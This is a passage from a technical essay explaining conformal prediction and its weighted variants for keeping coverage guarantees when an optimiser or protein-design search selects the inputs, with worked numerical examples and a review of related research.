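"Far" means different things in the two results. For Kristiadi and co-authors, it means moving without limit along a ray, which bounded pixel values don't allow. For Meinke and Hein, it means a large distance from the training data compared with the widths of the two densities. Neither result applies much to unfamiliar inputs close to the data, and closeness in pixels can be misleading. In a 28 by 28 image of alternating black and white columns, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel reverses all 784 pixels, so the image moves 28 units, the greatest possible distance. Switching 16 pixels between black and white, perhaps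 enough to turn a 7 into something that isn't a digit, moves an image only 4 units. A density wide enough to cover the harmless shift will therefore also cover the altered digit.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds however bad the model is. The user sets aside some labelled examples not used in training and computes a calibration score for each, such as the surrogate's error |y − f(x)|. The user then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the allowed error rate. For 999 scores and a 10% error rate, that is position 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

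If the 900th smallest of the 999 errors is 2.4 mm, the method predicts f(x) ± 2.4 mm for every new input. If the new input and the 999 others come from the same source in random order, the new input's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. There is therefore a 90% probability that its rank is 900 or lower, which means the error is no larger than 2.4 mm. This holds even if f is inaccurate, but a bad surrogate gets a wide interval.

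The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. The interval could contain the true value for 95% of common inputs but only 45% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the data, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration data. A conformal detector can therefore guarantee that it rejects at most 5% of normal images, but its rejection rate for unfamiliar ones has no guarantee.

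The guarantee fails for inputs chosen by an optimiser, even if the true process hasn't changed. The search favours inputs where the surrogate's error makes them appear to match the request, so the rank of a chosen input's error among the calibration errors is no longer random. The surrogate in the earlier example was badly wrong on 1,000 of a million inputs, and 100 of the 110 matches for one request were false. Calibration on 999 random inputs would include about one of the bad inputs, which would hardly affect the 900th smallest error. The interval would therefore contain the true value for about 90% of random inputs, but for at most 10 of the 110 matches, or 9%.

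### Correcting for the search

If the user knows how the search selects inputs, the calibration can take this into account. In 2019, Tibshirani and co-authors extended conformal prediction to new inputs from a different but known distribution. Each calibration example gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the distribution of the calibration inputs and q is that of the new inputs. The cut-off is now the score at which the examples' combined weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the weight of the new input.

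Suppose half the calibration inputs are easy, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 1 mm, and half are hard, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 5 mm. Ignoring small-sample effects, the ordinary cut-off for 90% coverage is 4 mm. If 90% of the designs are hard, an interval of ± 4 mm covers only 82% of all the designs. Weighting the easy inputs by 0.2 and the hard ones by 1.8 raises the cut-off to 4.4 mm and restores 90% coverage.

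The method can also return an infinite interval, which isn't useful. With 999 calibration examples whose weights average 1, a design with a weight above 111 accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight. The calibration examples then can't make up 90% of it, so the interval is infinite. This is a sensible result for a design in a region with almost no data.

In 2022, Fannjiang and co-authors addressed a further complication in protein design. The training data determine the model, and the model determines which proteins the search proposes, so q depends on the training data. This dependence is harmless with a separate calibration set, because the model and the search rule are fixed before calibration begins. But laboratory measurements are expensive, and researchers often want to use all of them for both training and calibration.

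The method tests each possible value y for the designed protein. It adds the design, with value y, to the n training examples. It then leaves out each of the n + 1 examples in turn, retrains the model on the rest, and calculates how likely the search would then have been to propose the omitted example. These probabilities determine the weights. The prediction set includes y if its score is not too large in the weighted comparison with the other examples. The guarantee is exact, but the retraining is practical only for models that are quick to update, such as linear regression.

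Fannjiang and co-authors used a search that draws proteins at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ·f(x)), where f(x) is the predicted quality. A larger λ yields proteins with higher predicted quality but wider prediction sets, so the engineer can see how much uncertainty comes with the better predictions.

The main obstacle to using this with Autoinverse is that nobody knows its q, the probability that the search ends at a particular input. Gradient descent takes each random starting point to a local optimum, which makes q very hard to calculate. The search may also end where calibration inputs never occur, so that p is zero and no finite weight exists. An engineer could avoid both problems by using the search to produce a list of candidates, measuring a random sample of them for calibration, and drawing the final design from the rest with a known formula. GUIDe is closer to meeting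 the requirement because it samples designs in proportion to a likelihood it can calculate, but its users would still need calibration data from a known distribution that covers the proposed designs.

The guarantee also covers only the selection that the formula describes. If the engineer draws 100 designs and builds the one with the best prediction, that choice favors good predictions more strongly than the formula does, and the selection effect returns.

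Later work has extended these methods to searches with several rounds and to choosing how to search. In 2024, Prinster and co-authors showed how to compute valid weights when a system repeatedly chooses inputs, measures them and retrains. In 2025, they used weighted conformal scores to monitor deployed models. Their method adapts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm when the shift becomes too severe for reweighting.

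Fannjiang and Park, also in 2025, applied the guarantee instead to whether a whole batch of designs meets a goal set by the user, for example that at least 10% of them exceed a certain quality. The method combines predictions for the designs from several search algorithms or settings with held-out measurements, weighted as before, to estimate how good each batch would be. With high probability, it selects only settings that meet the goal, and if it can't establish that any do, it selects none. The guarantee requires known density ratios. When users have to estimate these ratios from data, errors can invalidate the guarantee, and such errors are most likely where the designs differ most from anything measured before.
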